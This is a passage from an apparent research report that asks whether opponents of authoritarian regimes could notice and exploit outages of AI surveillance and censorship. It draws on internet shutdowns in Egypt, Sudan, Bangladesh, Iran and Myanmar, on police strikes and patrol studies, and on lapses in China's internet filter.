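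Maduro's government steered electricity to its supporters as a benefit. Because surveillance is a burden, a regime short of working systems would probably do the reverse and restore them first in the districts it trusted least. People could then have the least time to organize in the places where they were most likely to protest.

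## What internet shutdowns show

During an AI outage, people's phones would still work unless the government cut them off. In an internet shutdown, a government orders internet or mobile service stopped in a country or region. Protesters lose their communications, while the police keep their radios and usually some protected lines. Past shutdowns therefore show how quickly people can organize without networks, and how much time a regime could gain by ordering a shutdown while its AI was down.

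Governments ordered 271 internet shutdowns in 2025, according to a count cited in *Distributed Intelligent Ad Hoc Routing Agents for Communication at Protests* (Schmidheiser and Radenkovic, 2026). In the cases below, a shutdown did little to stop a protest whose time and place people already knew, but it was a much bigger obstacle for movements that still had to agree on a date.

### Egypt, January 28, 2011

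Protests against President Hosni Mubarak began on Tuesday, January 25, 2011, when an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 people reached Tahrir Square in central Cairo. The government blocked Facebook and Twitter for several hours that day. Just after midnight on Friday, January 28, it took all the major internet providers offline within minutes, except Noor Data Networks, which served the stock exchange. Mobile phones stopped working in most areas later that morning.

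More than 200,000 people filled central Cairo that day, according to Gerbaudo's *The 'Kill Switch' as 'Suicide Switch'* (2013). Protesters burned the ruling party's headquarters and dozens of police stations across the country. By 6 p.m. they had overwhelmed the police, and the government called in the army. The blackout lasted five days, and Mubarak resigned on February 11, two weeks after ordering it.

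On these estimates, the Cairo crowd grew four- to tenfold in three days, doubling every 22 to 36 hours. That is several times faster than in Leipzig and close to the slowest of the invented rates in the section on models.

The crowd defeated the police but never had to fight the army, which stayed mostly neutral and took power when Mubarak left. Egypt elected Mohamed Morsi president in 2012, and the army overthrew him a year later.

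### Did the cut make the protest bigger?

The political scientist Navid Hassanpour thinks Egypt's internet shutdown helped the 2011 protests spread. Until January 28 the Cairo protests had stayed in and around Tahrir Square, but that day they broke out across the city, in eight separate places by his count. Police could not contain them all at once. In *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest* (2017), Hassanpour quotes a Human Rights Watch official who was in Cairo that day and saw "too many protests in too many places." For comparison, he reconstructed the first day of protest, January 25, from dozens of emails that organizers had sent beforehand.

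His explanation is a version of the threshold model in which people see only their own contacts, not the whole crowd. Since most people stay home most of the time, having many contacts can keep a person from joining a protest.

As a simplified example, suppose a woman will join a protest once half of her contacts have. Two of her three neighbors are in the street, but none of the ten friends she follows online are. With the internet on, 2 of her 13 contacts are protesting (15 percent), so she stays home. When the government cuts it, her neighbors are her only contacts, and 2 of the 3 are protesting (67 percent), so she goes out.

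By the same arithmetic, a shutdown can also keep people at home. A man whose online friends are all protesting but whose neighbors are not would go out before the shutdown and stay in during it. A model of this kind therefore predicts that a shutdown will change where people protest, but not whether more of them will.

Gerbaudo interviewed 15 middle-class Egyptian activists, who gave two main reasons why the cut had brought people onto the streets. It made people angry, much as Nepal's ban on social media did in 2025. One activist had a cousin who mocked the idea of a revolution through Facebook, then joined the marches when the phones went dead. People also could no longer follow events from home, so some went out to look for brothers and sisters they could not call, or just to see what was happening.

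There are good reasons to doubt that the shutdown explains much of the growth. Organizers had already called a day of protest for that Friday, and the Muslim Brotherhood, the country's largest opposition movement, had backed it. Noon prayers would bring people to mosques all over Cairo at a known hour. This could account for the protest's size and its spread across the city even without the shutdown. Activists had also posted meeting points in advance, and the head of one human rights group had prepared a plan for losing the internet and phones.

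The movement had also been gaining momentum for three days. Gerbaudo accepts this and suggests that by then the movement no longer needed the internet. One organizer told him that the work had been 80 percent Facebook and 20 percent face to face before January 25, and the reverse afterwards.

Gerbaudo found the activists he interviewed through one another, so his sample would have missed people who stayed home because they could not find out where to go. Egypt is also only one case, and nobody knows how many people would have marched that Friday if their phones had worked. But losing nearly all electronic communication overnight did not stop a protest that Egyptians already knew about.

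### Comparing many shutdowns

In *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness*, Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo (2020) examined daily counts of peaceful demonstrations and riots, taken from the conflict database ACLED, in African countries that cut the internet or social media between January 2017 and early May 2019. Overall, they found no strong, clear effect in either direction. Where people had already been protesting for some time, a shutdown was usually followed by a spike in protest or by continued protest. In Ethiopia, the number of simultaneous peaceful demonstrations peaked on November 29, 2017, before a social media shutdown, and again on December 19, in the middle of it.

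Rydzak and colleagues make clear that these findings come from comparing graphs, not from statistical tests. Peaceful protest tends to come in bursts with rests between them, so a spike after a shutdown may just be the next burst. Good Authority's *Why are so many African leaders shutting off the Internet in 2019* also reports that governments tend to cut the internet after intense demonstrations that threaten their hold on power. Movements strong enough to provoke a shutdown may therefore be the ones most likely to survive it.

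India orders more internet shutdowns than any other country, usually in one or a few districts at a time. Rydzak's earlier *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019) found that violence increased in the days after a shutdown began, compared with unrest during which the internet stayed on. The effect on peaceful protest was highly inconsistent. Rydzak interprets this as people switching to violence because a riot needs less coordination than a march. But Miner's *Strategic disruptions* (2025) found that Indian shutdowns fit a pattern of targeting political opponents. Places that lose the internet therefore differ from places that keep it even before the shutdown, and those differences may explain some of the extra violence.

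A study of Myanmar offers stronger evidence of cause and effect. Six weeks after the 2021 coup, the army ordered phone companies to block mobile data nationwide. The block hit every township at once, but it changed less in those where coverage was already poor. In *Technology of liberation or control?*, Fertig modeled radio signals to estimate how many people in each township had reliable mobile internet. He then used difference-in-differences, as Morales-Arilla did for Venezuela, to compare changes in protest between well-connected and poorly connected townships.

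Daily Facebook posts fell by more than half, and the number of protests fell by about 25 percent. For every extra 10,000 connected people in a township, protests fell by a further 8 to 9 percent over the following weeks. Fertig found no matching change in armed clashes or attacks on civilians.

The 25 percent figure compares the periods before and after the cut, so it includes people whom that month's shootings frightened off the streets. The comparison between townships is stronger, but the army declared martial law in parts of Yangon, a well-connected city, at about the time of the cut. If soldiers had kept people there at home, attacks on civilians would probably have changed too. They did not, which is some reason to believe that the lost connection mattered.

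Fertig's result seems to contradict the African one, but both studies count protests, not protesters. If a shutdown splits one crowd of 80,000 into eight crowds of 10,000, as Hassanpour thinks happened in Cairo, the count rises eightfold even though no more people are protesting. The count could also fall while the same number of people gather at fewer protests. So neither study measures how much a shutdown changes the total number of protesters, which the timing condition requires.

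During Myanmar's later shutdowns, Facebook use still fell most in well-connected townships, but the effect on protest was no longer statistically significant. By then the army was arresting growing numbers of people for their posts, and Fertig thinks that users had stopped discussing politics online. A shutdown does little to hinder protest when people are already too afraid to organize online. If an AI outage disabled censorship and monitoring, and people noticed, the internet might become useful to them again, which would give the regime more reason to cut it.

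### What shutdowns accompany

The Syrian government cut the internet while fighting a civil war. Gohdes (2015) in *Pulling the plug* compared daily records of government killings with nationwide blackouts. The records run from March 2011 to September 2013, according to Myers West (2015) in *Syria*. Gohdes found significantly more killings during blackouts, especially where government troops were fighting armed groups.

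Gohdes concludes that the blackouts were part of military operations, meant to keep the other side from coordinating. She also tested whether the government was trying to hide what it was doing, by estimating how many deaths had gone unrecorded before and during the blackouts, and found no support for that explanation. The study does not measure protest, and rebels under attack are in a different position from people deciding whether to march. Still, the findings suggest that a shutdown may be the first sign of an assault.

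A shutdown can also deprive the government of information, because police who rely on people's messages to find organizers lose that source when they cut the network. The Hertie School's *The connection between internet accessibility and state violence* describes Gohdes's later work on Syria, which links better internet access to more targeted violence by the regime, and restricted access to more indiscriminate violence. During an AI outage, police would lose less by cutting the network, since they would already be struggling to sort the messages.

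### Sudan, June 2019

Egyptians knew about their march before they lost their phones. Sudan's opposition had to arrange one afterwards.

Sudan's army removed President Omar al-Bashir in April 2019 after four months of protest, but thousands of people kept up a sit-in outside its headquarters in Khartoum to demand civilian rule. On June 3 paramilitaries attacked the sit-in and killed more than 100 people. The generals then shut down internet access across the country.

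Calls and text messages still worked, and the opposition had an organization that did not depend on Facebook. The Sudanese Professionals Association brought together 17 unions of doctors, teachers, lawyers and others. It had already organized under a block the previous winter, when Bashir's government cut off social media for 68 days. Rydzak and colleagues report that Facebook's share of social media page views in Sudan fell from about 56 percent to under 10 percent during that block, while the marches continued.

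A general strike began on June 9, six days after the massacre, and closed much of Khartoum for three days. The association had led a two-day strike in late May, so workers had recent evidence that others would join.

The march took longer to organize. Neighborhood committees went door to door, handed out leaflets, painted the date on walls and held small evening meetings. On June 30, 27 days after the massacre, at least tens of thousands of people marched in Khartoum and other cities, and several died. Five days later the generals agreed to share power with civilians, but the army ended that arrangement with another coup in October 2021.

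The organizers probably needed fewer than those 27 days. They had reasons to wait for June 30, which was the anniversary of the coup that brought Bashir to power and about when an African Union deadline for handing power to civilians ran out. People were also recovering from a massacre. The strike is a better guide to how fast an experienced organization can act offline, though workers could join it by staying home. A movement without 17 unions behind it would presumably need longer.

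### Bangladesh, July and August 2024

Students in Bangladesh began protesting at the start of July 2024 against a quota that reserved government jobs for descendants of veterans of the 1971 independence war. After police and ruling-party supporters killed several protesters on July 16, the government cut mobile data, and on the evening of July 18 it also cut broadband.

The protests continued after the internet went down. Students had already called a nationwide blockade, and July 19 was the deadliest day of the month. At midnight the government imposed a curfew and sent in the army, and over the next few days the streets emptied. Broadband began to return on July 23 and mobile data on July 28. By August 3 a huge crowd in Dhaka was demanding that Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina resign. She fled the country on August 5, as crowds marched on the capital despite a new curfew and another internet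 cut. The UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people had died.

*Internet blackouts and digital authoritarianism* (2025), a qualitative study of the uprising in Bangladesh, finds that coordination stalled during the shutdown. Protesters mobilized again as people uploaded their delayed videos and Bangladeshis abroad collected them. The government had delayed the evidence of its killings, and people then saw it all within a few days.

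Bangladeshis abroad also kept organizing, since the blackout did not reach them. For *How do the Global South Diasporas Mobilize for Transnational Political Change?*, Das, Prio and colleagues (2026) interviewed emigrants who had stopped sending money home through official channels because they wanted to deprive the government of foreign currency.

Mass protest took about two weeks to return in full after the broadband cut. Most of that delay could be due to the curfew, because protest did not drop on the one full day of blackout before the curfew.

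### Iran, January 2026

Iran's protests began on December 28, 2025, over soaring inflation, as Eco-Business' *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* reports. From the next day, people in Tehran and several provincial cities had very slow internet or none, mostly in commercial and government districts and places where protest was likely. Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026), in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*, cite field reports that the authorities were disrupting service at single cell towers and local exchanges. Disruption on that scale may not show up in national traffic figures. Users' phones seemed to be connected, but apps would not load.

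Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last Shah, called on people to come out at 8 p.m. on January 8 and 9. Internet traffic began to collapse at about 8 p.m. Tehran time on January 8 and had almost stopped by 10:15.

During its 2019 shutdown, Iran mostly withdrew the routing announcements that tell the rest of the internet how to reach its networks. This time it left about 98 percent of its ordinary (IPv4) address space announced and blocked traffic with filters at the edge of the network. At first it also cut its own domestic network, landlines, and the privileged SIM cards it gives to approved users. Only about 3 percent of the probes researchers sent from abroad got an answer, and those answers may have been measurement errors or come from lines the government had kept for itself.

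Traffic began a lasting recovery only on January 26, after 18 days. Even then it was at a quarter of its old level, because the government let people reach only a list of approved services. Aceto and colleagues estimate that the shutdown lasted about ten days, but the traffic that reappeared on January 18 soon dropped back to almost nothing.

Human rights groups say the worst of the killing happened on the first two nights. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, a 2026 report from the digital rights group Access Now, lists 7,002 killings confirmed by February 12 and more than 11,730 cases still under investigation. The section on AI coercion outages gives the higher estimate of more than 30,000 dead. Access Now calls the blackout a clear effort to hide abuses. The backlog of cases is consistent with that view, but killing on this scale would take months to document even with the internet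 on. Gohdes's test in Syria is also a reason not to assume that the blackout was meant to hide abuses.

The internet shutdown came too late to keep people at home on January 8, because they already knew when to gather. It must have made protests harder to arrange for the following week. By mid-January the street protests had largely ended, but people who had seen security forces fire into crowds had enough reason to stay home even without a shutdown.

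### How much time a shutdown takes from protesters

| Case | Known before the cut | From the cut to the next mass protest or strike | What else kept people home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | Marches after Friday prayers | About 12 hours | Police, until they lost control that day |
| Iran, 2026 | A call for 8 p.m. | The same evening | Mass killing |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | A nationwide blockade | The next day, then about two weeks | Army curfew |
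| Sudan, 2019 | No new date | 6 days (strike), 27 days (march) | A massacre |

If people already know when and where to go, a shutdown adds almost nothing to the time they need. For a movement that is still growing, Fertig's figure allows a rough estimate of the delay. If a crowd would have doubled each day and a shutdown cuts the number of newcomers by a quarter, the crowd grows by 75 percent a day instead. Growing from 500 people to 100,000 then takes 9.5 days rather than 7.6, or about a quarter longer. This estimate assumes that a drop in the number of protests reflects an equal drop in recruitment, which nobody has shown.

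A movement that has not yet set a date for its protest is in a much worse position. Sudan's unions needed six days even though they were unusually well prepared. Messaging apps that pass texts directly from phone to phone would help, but Schmidheiser and Radenkovic report that with one such system, Anix, a message may take close to a day to reach 90 percent of the network. Most software faults last a few hours. If an AI outage came as a surprise and the regime cut the internet early, people starting from nothing would probably need an outage on the scale of the one caused by the Daejeon fire to have any chance to organize.

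Regimes can also shut down the internet quickly. Egypt's internet providers went offline within minutes, and Iran's traffic took a little over two hours to stop. A government that fears for its survival can bear the cost. Eco-Business quotes an estimate of $37.4 million a day for Iran, so a two-day shutdown during a software repair would cost about $75 million. A government can also act before a crowd forms. Uganda shut down the internet two days before its January 2026 election and kept it off for 101 hours.

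A regime that shuts down the internet during an AI outage would have to make sure it could still carry out repairs. If its AI runs in a distant data center, cutting the network could also disconnect the engineers and the cameras. Egypt's exemption for the stock exchange shows that a government can keep selected lines open if it has worked out beforehand which ones it needs.

### When a shutdown gives the regime away

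Egypt's communications shutdown in January 2011 made the government's fear common knowledge. On January 26, the main state newspaper reported that the people in Tahrir Square had come to congratulate the police. Two days later, the government turned off the phones. A student asked the sociologist Paolo Gerbaudo how state television could deny that there was any protest while the government was cutting off the internet.

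A shutdown is weaker evidence about a regime's strength where people are used to shutdowns. Rydzak and colleagues list school examinations among the usual official reasons for them, along with riots, elections, terrorist attacks and disinformation. Someone who loses the internet every exam season will not assume that the government is about to fall. The evidence is strongest when the shutdown is national, has no believable explanation, and comes when people are already angry.

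A national shutdown would therefore be risky for a regime whose AI had failed without anyone outside noticing. It would slow down people without a plan, but the whole country would also realize that something was wrong, and people with a plan might decide to act that day. Iran has used less conspicuous methods. In September 2022 it cut mobile networks only at night, for about 100 hours in total over two weeks, and kept fixed lines running to limit the economic damage. The local slowdowns of December 2025 were even harder to recognize, since people could mistake them for a bad connection.

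## Could opponents learn that monitoring had lapsed?

An AI outage is harder to notice than a phone outage, because a camera looks the same whether or not the software behind it can recognize a face. Opponents of a regime could live through an entire outage without knowing it had happened.

Nobody has measured how long the public takes to notice that police AI has failed. The closest evidence comes from well-publicized police strikes, unannounced gaps in patrols, and times when a censored internet suddenly opened or closed.

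### When everyone knows the police are gone

On the morning of October 7, 1969, Montreal's police went to an arena to argue about pay instead of starting the 8 a.m. shift. Time's *City Without Cops* puts the first bank robbery at 11:20 a.m., and shops began closing by noon. Robbers hit six or seven banks that day, and The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Murray Hill Riot (Montreal's Night of Terror)* counts more than 450 break-ins. Sherman and Weisburd (1992), in *Does Patrol Prevent Crime?*, cite an estimate from the time that burglaries rose 13-fold and bank robberies 50-fold. The bank robbery figure implies a normal rate of about one a week, so one more or one fewer that day would have changed the estimated increase a lot.

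A crowd with a political grievance also formed that evening. Montreal's taxi drivers had long resented a limousine company's monopoly at the airport, and they had an organization, the Mouvement de libération du taxi. According to The Press' *Police Strike in Montreal* (1969), about 200 drivers used the unpoliced streets to revive the dispute. They marched from city hall to the company's garage, and students, separatists and members of a motorcycle club joined them, bringing the crowd to about 800. Some 25 provincial police officers tried to stop them but had to retreat. Rioters burned buses, wrecked a restaurant that the mayor owned and looted downtown shops. The province ordered the police back to work by midnight, and the returning officers soon made more than 60 arrests.

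So a group with a grievance and an obvious target needed about ten hours to exploit a lapse that the whole city knew about. But 800 people in a city of more than a million is far short of mass mobilization, and the riot ended when the police came back. Time reports that ordinary citizens mostly did little more than run red lights.

Brazil has had many more police strikes, although its constitution forbids them. The most important are by the military police, the state forces that patrol the streets. Aziani (2022), in *What happens when the police go on strike?*, studied one in the state of Ceará that lasted from February 19 to March 1, 2020. Police associations claimed that about 65 percent of patrol officers had stopped work. Soldiers replaced some of them, and after accounting for this, Aziani estimates that policing fell by roughly half. Homicides were 110 to 250 percent higher than he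 forecast they would have been without the strike, based on weekly counts since 2015.

*Less Policing, More Violence* (Guerra, 2022) uses daily data from two earlier police strikes to compare small areas in the affected states with areas in neighboring states where the police were working. The strikes lasted six days in Ceará, at the turn of 2012, and twelve days in Bahia soon afterwards. *When the State steps down* (Mancha, 2022) covers 29 strikes with daily data for whole states, and *Police and Crime* (Cardoso and Resende, 2018) uses monthly data for 3,597 municipalities.

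| Study | Strikes | Data | Rise in homicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aziani | Ceará, 2020 | Weekly | 110 to 250% |
| Guerra | Ceará, 2011–12 | Daily | 147% |
| Guerra | Bahia, 2012 | Daily | 77% |
| Mancha | 29 strikes, 2000–2019 | Daily | 45% |
| Cardoso and Resende | Large strikes, 2010–2014 | Monthly | 16% |

The last two results conflict less than they appear to, because Mancha's strikes lasted eight days on average, and a 45 percent rise for eight days averages out to about 12 percent over a month.

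The daily data are the most useful for the question of timing. Mancha found that homicides were 65 percent above average on the second and third days of a strike, well above the figure for strikes as a whole. Guerra concludes that criminals' beliefs about the risk of arrest became more accurate as the days passed. Even a lapse that was in the news may therefore have taken a day or so to have its full effect. However, officers in Ceará joined the 2020 strike over several days, so the peak could also have been delayed because the police took time to leave the streets.

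These studies measure crime by individuals and small groups, not coordinated political protest. A robber only has to know that the police are gone, but a protester also has to know that others know it, which is the common knowledge problem from the section on models. The most organized offenders in these studies were gangs. Mancha attributes about 70 percent of the extra deaths during the 2020 strike, in the Fortaleza districts that gangs were fighting over, to killings of suspected gang members. He argues that each gang attacked partly because it expected its rival to attack first. That gives gangs a reason to hurry that protesters do not have.

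A police strike also removes the officers who would make arrests on the spot, while an AI outage leaves them at work. Even a widely known strike does not always change behavior. Aziani cites a 1983 study of police strikes in eleven US cities that found no effect on property crime.

### When the public does not know

Milan had short gaps in policing every day, and robbers seem never to have exploited them. *Police Disruption and Performance* (Mastrobuoni, 2015) covers a period when the two police forces that patrol the city swapped districts at each of the four daily shift changes. When cars were short, a crew had to drive to headquarters in the city center and hand its car to the next crew, which then drove out to a different district. The two drives took about half an hour on average.

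Mastrobuoni examined every robbery of a business in Milan from January 2009 to June 2011. Police were 30 percent less likely to solve a robbery during a shift change, and the whole difference came from robberies far from headquarters. Robbers who knew this would have targeted distant shops during shift changes, such as the one at 7 p.m., but robbers were no more likely to choose distant shops then than at other times.

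The robbers had money at stake, many were repeat offenders, and they had more than 3,600 shift changes to learn from. But the gaps were hard to spot. Patrol cars were still on the road, only some shift changes involved a shortage of cars, and robbers could not tell which districts would be affected. Each gap was also brief, whereas a five-day outage would give people far more time to notice, though most would not be looking for it as actively as a professional robber.

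A year-long experiment in Kansas City in the early 1970s tested a much longer gap. Police stopped routine patrols in five districts, doubled or tripled them in five others and left five unchanged. Crime did not change significantly, and surveys found that residents had not noticed the difference. Sherman and Weisburd give good reasons to distrust the result on crime. With only 15 districts, even a 300 percent rise in outdoor robberies was not statistically significant, and police cars answering calls may have kept almost as many police in the "unpatrolled" districts as before. This second problem also weakens the finding about residents, who may have had little to notice.

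### Why fear outlasts enforcement

Surveillance can deter people even when nobody is watching, because they respond to the risk they believe they face. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison around this idea in the late 18th century. Prisoners in his "panopticon" could not see into the central watchtower, so they had to behave as if a guard were always there.

In the invented example from the section on models, a protester normally has a 0.30 chance of being caught on the day, and an outage cuts it to 0.05. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the cameras are down will estimate the risk as 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.275, hardly lower than usual. Someone who thinks the chance is 50 percent will estimate it as 0.175. Rumors of an outage would therefore reduce fear less than certainty would.

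Studies of police patrols have tried to measure how long such fear lasts. For a year from December 1988, police in Minneapolis gave extra patrols to 55 high-crime spots chosen at random from 110. Calls about minor crime fell by 16 percent compared with the other spots. The department officially cut the extra patrols by a third in mid-June, yet the benefit lasted another six weeks, which Sherman and Weisburd call a "free bonus" of deterrence.

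A simpler explanation for much of that bonus is that offenders may have been responding to police who were still there. In the study's own figures, observers still counted more than twice as much police time at the favored spots as at the others until August. The ratio then fell to 1.2 to 1, and the bonus disappeared.

Evidence from Fortaleza covers shorter periods but comes from far more cases. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (Carvalho and Guerra, 2025) analyzes 3,423 "blitzes" from 2012 and 2013, in which police blocked a stretch of street for five or six hours and searched about 100 vehicles. Commanders varied the places and times to surprise drivers. Violent crime nearby fell by 35 percent during a blitz and rose by 6 percent immediately after it. Two to three days later, it was again lower than it would otherwise have been, by enough to cancel out the rise.

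Carvalho and Guerra interpret the later drop as residual deterrence and think unpredictability helped cause it. The timing is odd, though, because if offenders stayed away because they remembered the police, crime should have been lowest just after the blitz and then gradually risen. Perhaps a few people waited for the officers to leave, while everyone else took a day or two to hear about the blitz.

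Residual deterrence would probably last longer in an AI outage than after a police blitz, because people in Fortaleza could see the police drive away, but people living under the regime cannot see face recognition stop. They have also lived with the cameras for years, and may know someone who went to prison because of them.

### What happens when censorship opens or closes

The public can detect a failure of censorship more easily than a failure of cameras, because people can see what is online. Yet many people do not look, even when somebody gives them the means to do so.

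For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities in late 2015. They excluded those who already had software for getting around China's internet filter and gave two-thirds of the rest a free tool for 18 months. Only 53 percent of the students who got the tool without further encouragement ever activated it, despite six rounds of reminders. About a quarter of those offered it activated it on the first day. In contrast, 86 percent activated a free video subscription that arrived at the same time, so the low uptake wasn't due to students ignoring their email. Among the students who actively used the tool, fewer than 5 percent regularly read foreign news.

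Other students also received quizzes with small cash prizes for finding answers on the Chinese-language site of the *New York Times*. They began reading the site for almost six minutes a week and continued after the prizes stopped. Chen and Yang take this as evidence that the students had underestimated the value of uncensored news, and that fear had not been the main obstacle to reading it. Yang told the American Economic Association that people need to be told where to look.

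News also spread slowly from the students who found it. When a student actively read foreign sites and knew about a censored event, a roommate became 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too.

This suggests that China's internet filter could fail silently for days before most people learned of it. These students had received personal messages saying they could now get through, and nobody would get such a message in an outage. A failure of censorship inside Chinese apps would be different, because forbidden posts would appear in people's ordinary feeds. The students also had no particular reason to want foreign news in most weeks, whereas more people would look for it in a crisis.

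People react much faster when censorship takes something away. China suddenly blocked Instagram on September 29, 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong. One app for getting around the filter rose from 1,229th among iPhone downloads in China the day before to sixth that day. On one discussion forum, users were at one point posting several new tutorials a minute, according to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*. In a sample of location-tagged posts, the number of daily Instagram users in China fell by only about half. Some people who got around the block went on to other forbidden sites, and new Twitter accounts in China jumped more than 600 percent that day.

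Instagram's users noticed the block because it interrupted a daily habit. People would be less likely to notice an outage of the censors, since few regularly check whether a site that has been blocked for years is still blocked.

Some people discover lapses in censorship by chance. In February 2012, internet users in parts of China found they could reach Google+, a normally blocked social network. Within days they had filled Barack Obama's page with hundreds of comments, some of them jokes and others appeals for jailed dissidents. In March 2016, Google's search engine became reachable for a little under two hours around midnight on a Sunday, apparently because the filter did not yet recognize some new Google servers. Some users noticed and told others online, but access ended before most of the country woke up. No street protest is known to have followed either lapse.

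### What outside observers can measure

Several groups outside the Chinese government test the country's internet filtering. Volunteers for OONI, the Open Observatory of Network Interference, run an app that tries to open a list of websites and compares the results with those from an uncensored connection. GreatFire, an anti-censorship group, repeatedly tests whether particular sites load from inside China. The Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto has sent test messages between accounts on Chinese chat apps to find out which words and images never arrive.

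These methods can catch a short event. On August 20, 2025, China's filter disrupted almost all encrypted web traffic with the outside world for 74 minutes, starting shortly after midnight. Researchers who monitor the filter published a technical analysis the same day, after the disruption had ended. Users also noticed the failure because the filter was blocking too much. If a filter let everything through, users would not complain, and researchers would depend on their scheduled tests to find the failure.

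Outside measurements also cover only part of what a regime does with AI. They can show that a foreign site loads in Shanghai, but not whether cameras there still recognize faces. And the people who most need the results would have trouble reading them, because China blocks many of the sites that publish them.

### The White Paper protests

China's largest recent wave of political protest began after a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people on November 24, 2022. Many Chinese blamed pandemic restrictions for trapping the victims. People protested in Urumqi the next day and in Shanghai on the night of November 26, and by the 27th crowds had gathered in several other cities and on university campuses. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper. Videos of the protests spread on Chinese platforms that weekend faster than censors removed them.

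People did not necessarily go out because they saw the videos survive and realized that the censors had lost control. *Unveiling the Dynamics of Censorship, COVID-19 Regulations, and Protest* (Zhou, Luceri and Ferrara, 2023) compared 1,249 articles that Chinese censors had removed with 1.6 million comments on the main Chinese-language forum on Reddit. Writers kept returning to pandemic restrictions through 2022 even though censors kept deleting their articles. Protesters in November also shouted slogans from earlier incidents that censors had tried to erase, including the hanging of a banner from a Beijing bridge on October 13.

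This is evidence that censorship had failed to make people forget, but not that anyone thought it had lapsed. Much of what people did that year suggests they thought it was still in force. They replaced sensitive words with others that sounded alike, and circulated an article with its text blurred as if it had been censored. Holding up blank paper also makes sense as a joke about censors who were still working.

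The study looks for links between censorship and online activity over weeks, so it could hardly have detected a reaction to an overwhelmed system in protests that spread in three days. A proper test would use the times when posts were published and deleted. If deletions slowed before new cities joined, and users remarked on it, that would be good evidence that people had noticed the lapse. If deletions slowed only after the crowds appeared, the protests had probably overwhelmed the censors. The fire is also enough to explain the speed, since it gave people in every locked-down city the same reason to be angry and afraid on the same night.

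### The signals opponents might have

When a commercial AI service fails, its customers notice within minutes because they are trying to use it, and they can confirm the outage with each other on public complaint sites. The police who use a police system also notice when it stops, but they have orders to keep quiet and good reasons to obey them.

Opponents also could not safely infer from a public outage that the police had lost their AI systems, since the government version of Claude seems to have stayed up when the public version failed in June 2026.

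Opponents would have to rely on indirect signs. The table's ratings are judgments based on the cases in this report, because nobody has tested these signs in an actual outage.

| Sign | Speed | Reliability | Common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden posts stay up | Hours to days | Poor for one post, better for many | Only if a post becomes very widely seen |
| Fines or arrests do not follow | Days for automatic fines, weeks or more for arrests | Poor | No |
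| Checkpoints go back to paper | Minutes | Good for that checkpoint, poor for anything else | Among the people in line |
| An insider talks | Minutes, or never | Good if the insider is genuine, but hard to check | Only if the news reaches a mass audience |
| Foreign or exile media report it | Hours to days | Depends on their source | Yes, if most people follow the same channel |

Surviving posts are strong evidence of an outage only when people can pool many of them. Freedom House found that about a third of the protest posts it sampled were still online while the censors were working normally. Suppose all such posts survive during an outage, and a person initially puts the chance of an outage today at 1 in 1,000. Each surviving post they see then triples the odds of an outage. One post raises the probability to 0.3 percent, five to about 20 percent, and ten to about 98 percent.

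That calculation overstates how much opponents could learn, because it treats each post as a separate test. Censors may decide to tolerate a whole subject for a week, in which case ten surviving posts about it are little better evidence of an outage than one. Human reviewers would also still delete some posts during an outage. And people would have to write the ten posts knowing that the police may read them when the system returns.

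The absence of arrests is even weaker evidence. Belarusian authorities were still arresting people for the 2020 marches years afterwards, so a week without arrests after a protest means very little. A halt in automatic penalties is more revealing. An Iranian woman who is usually fined for driving without a headscarf would notice if the fines stopped, and she might begin to suspect a fault if her friends' fines stopped too. But a government may also relax enforcement on purpose, which looks the same from the outside.

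People would notice an outage fastest at checkpoints, because they use the equipment themselves. If the gates in the Moscow Metro stopped accepting faces as payment, passengers would know within minutes, and they would see that others in the line knew too. But they would learn only that the gates had failed, since the cameras above them might still be working. Officers checking papers by hand would also make the station look more closely policed than usual.

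An insider could tell opponents about an outage before engineers had found the cause. But few people would know about a serious failure in its first hour, so the security service would have a short list of suspects. The public often learns of faults in police systems very late. In one case, which involved missing protection rather than an outage, a database of Shanghai police records on what may have been a billion people was reachable from the open internet for more than a year. The public learned of it only because a thief offered the data for sale in June 2022.

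Foreign broadcasts can do the most to create common knowledge, even when they are wrong. On the evening of November 9, 1989, the East German official Günter Schabowski mistakenly told reporters that new rules for travel to the West took effect immediately. The border guards had no such orders. West German television, which most East Germans could receive, reported that the border was open, and crowds went to the crossings to see for themselves. About four and a half hours after Schabowski's remark, the officer in charge at Bornholmer Strasse gave up and opened the gate.

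A false report of a lapse can cause a real one if enough people act on it together. East Germans were unusually well placed to do this because they had been watching the same foreign channels for decades and the police had already let huge marches pass for a month. To see a similar report, a Chinese citizen would need software that gets around the filter, and the students in Chen and Yang's study rarely looked for foreign news even when they had such software.

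### A lapse that might be a trap

People who notice a lapse may suspect that the regime staged it, and Chinese history gives them reason to. During the Hundred Flowers campaign of 1956 and 1957, Mao Zedong encouraged intellectuals to criticize the Communist Party. After they did, the party labeled at least 550,000 people "rightists," and many lost their jobs or went to labor camps. Mao later described the campaign as luring snakes out of their holes. Historians disagree about whether he planned it as a trap or was startled by the criticism and claimed afterwards that he had planned it.

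The fear of a trap can cancel out the benefit of noticing an outage. Take the same invented risks as before, 0.30 on an ordinary day and 0.05 in a real outage, and suppose that a protester who walks into a trap has a 0.60 chance of being caught. If q is the probability that the lapse is a trap, the total risk is

**0.05 × (1 − q) + 0.60 × q**

This exceeds the ordinary 0.30 when q is above about 45 percent. Someone who thinks a trap is as likely as a real failure would therefore be more afraid to protest during an apparent outage than on a normal day.

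An apparent lapse in monitoring is less likely to be a trap the more widespread it is. A police force could easily let a few forbidden posts stand to see who replies, so a small group that notices something odd on one platform has reason to be suspicious. Pretending that surveillance had failed across the whole country would be reckless, because the regime might draw out a crowd it could not control, as the East German government did by accident. A nationwide failure would also be the hardest for a regime to hide.

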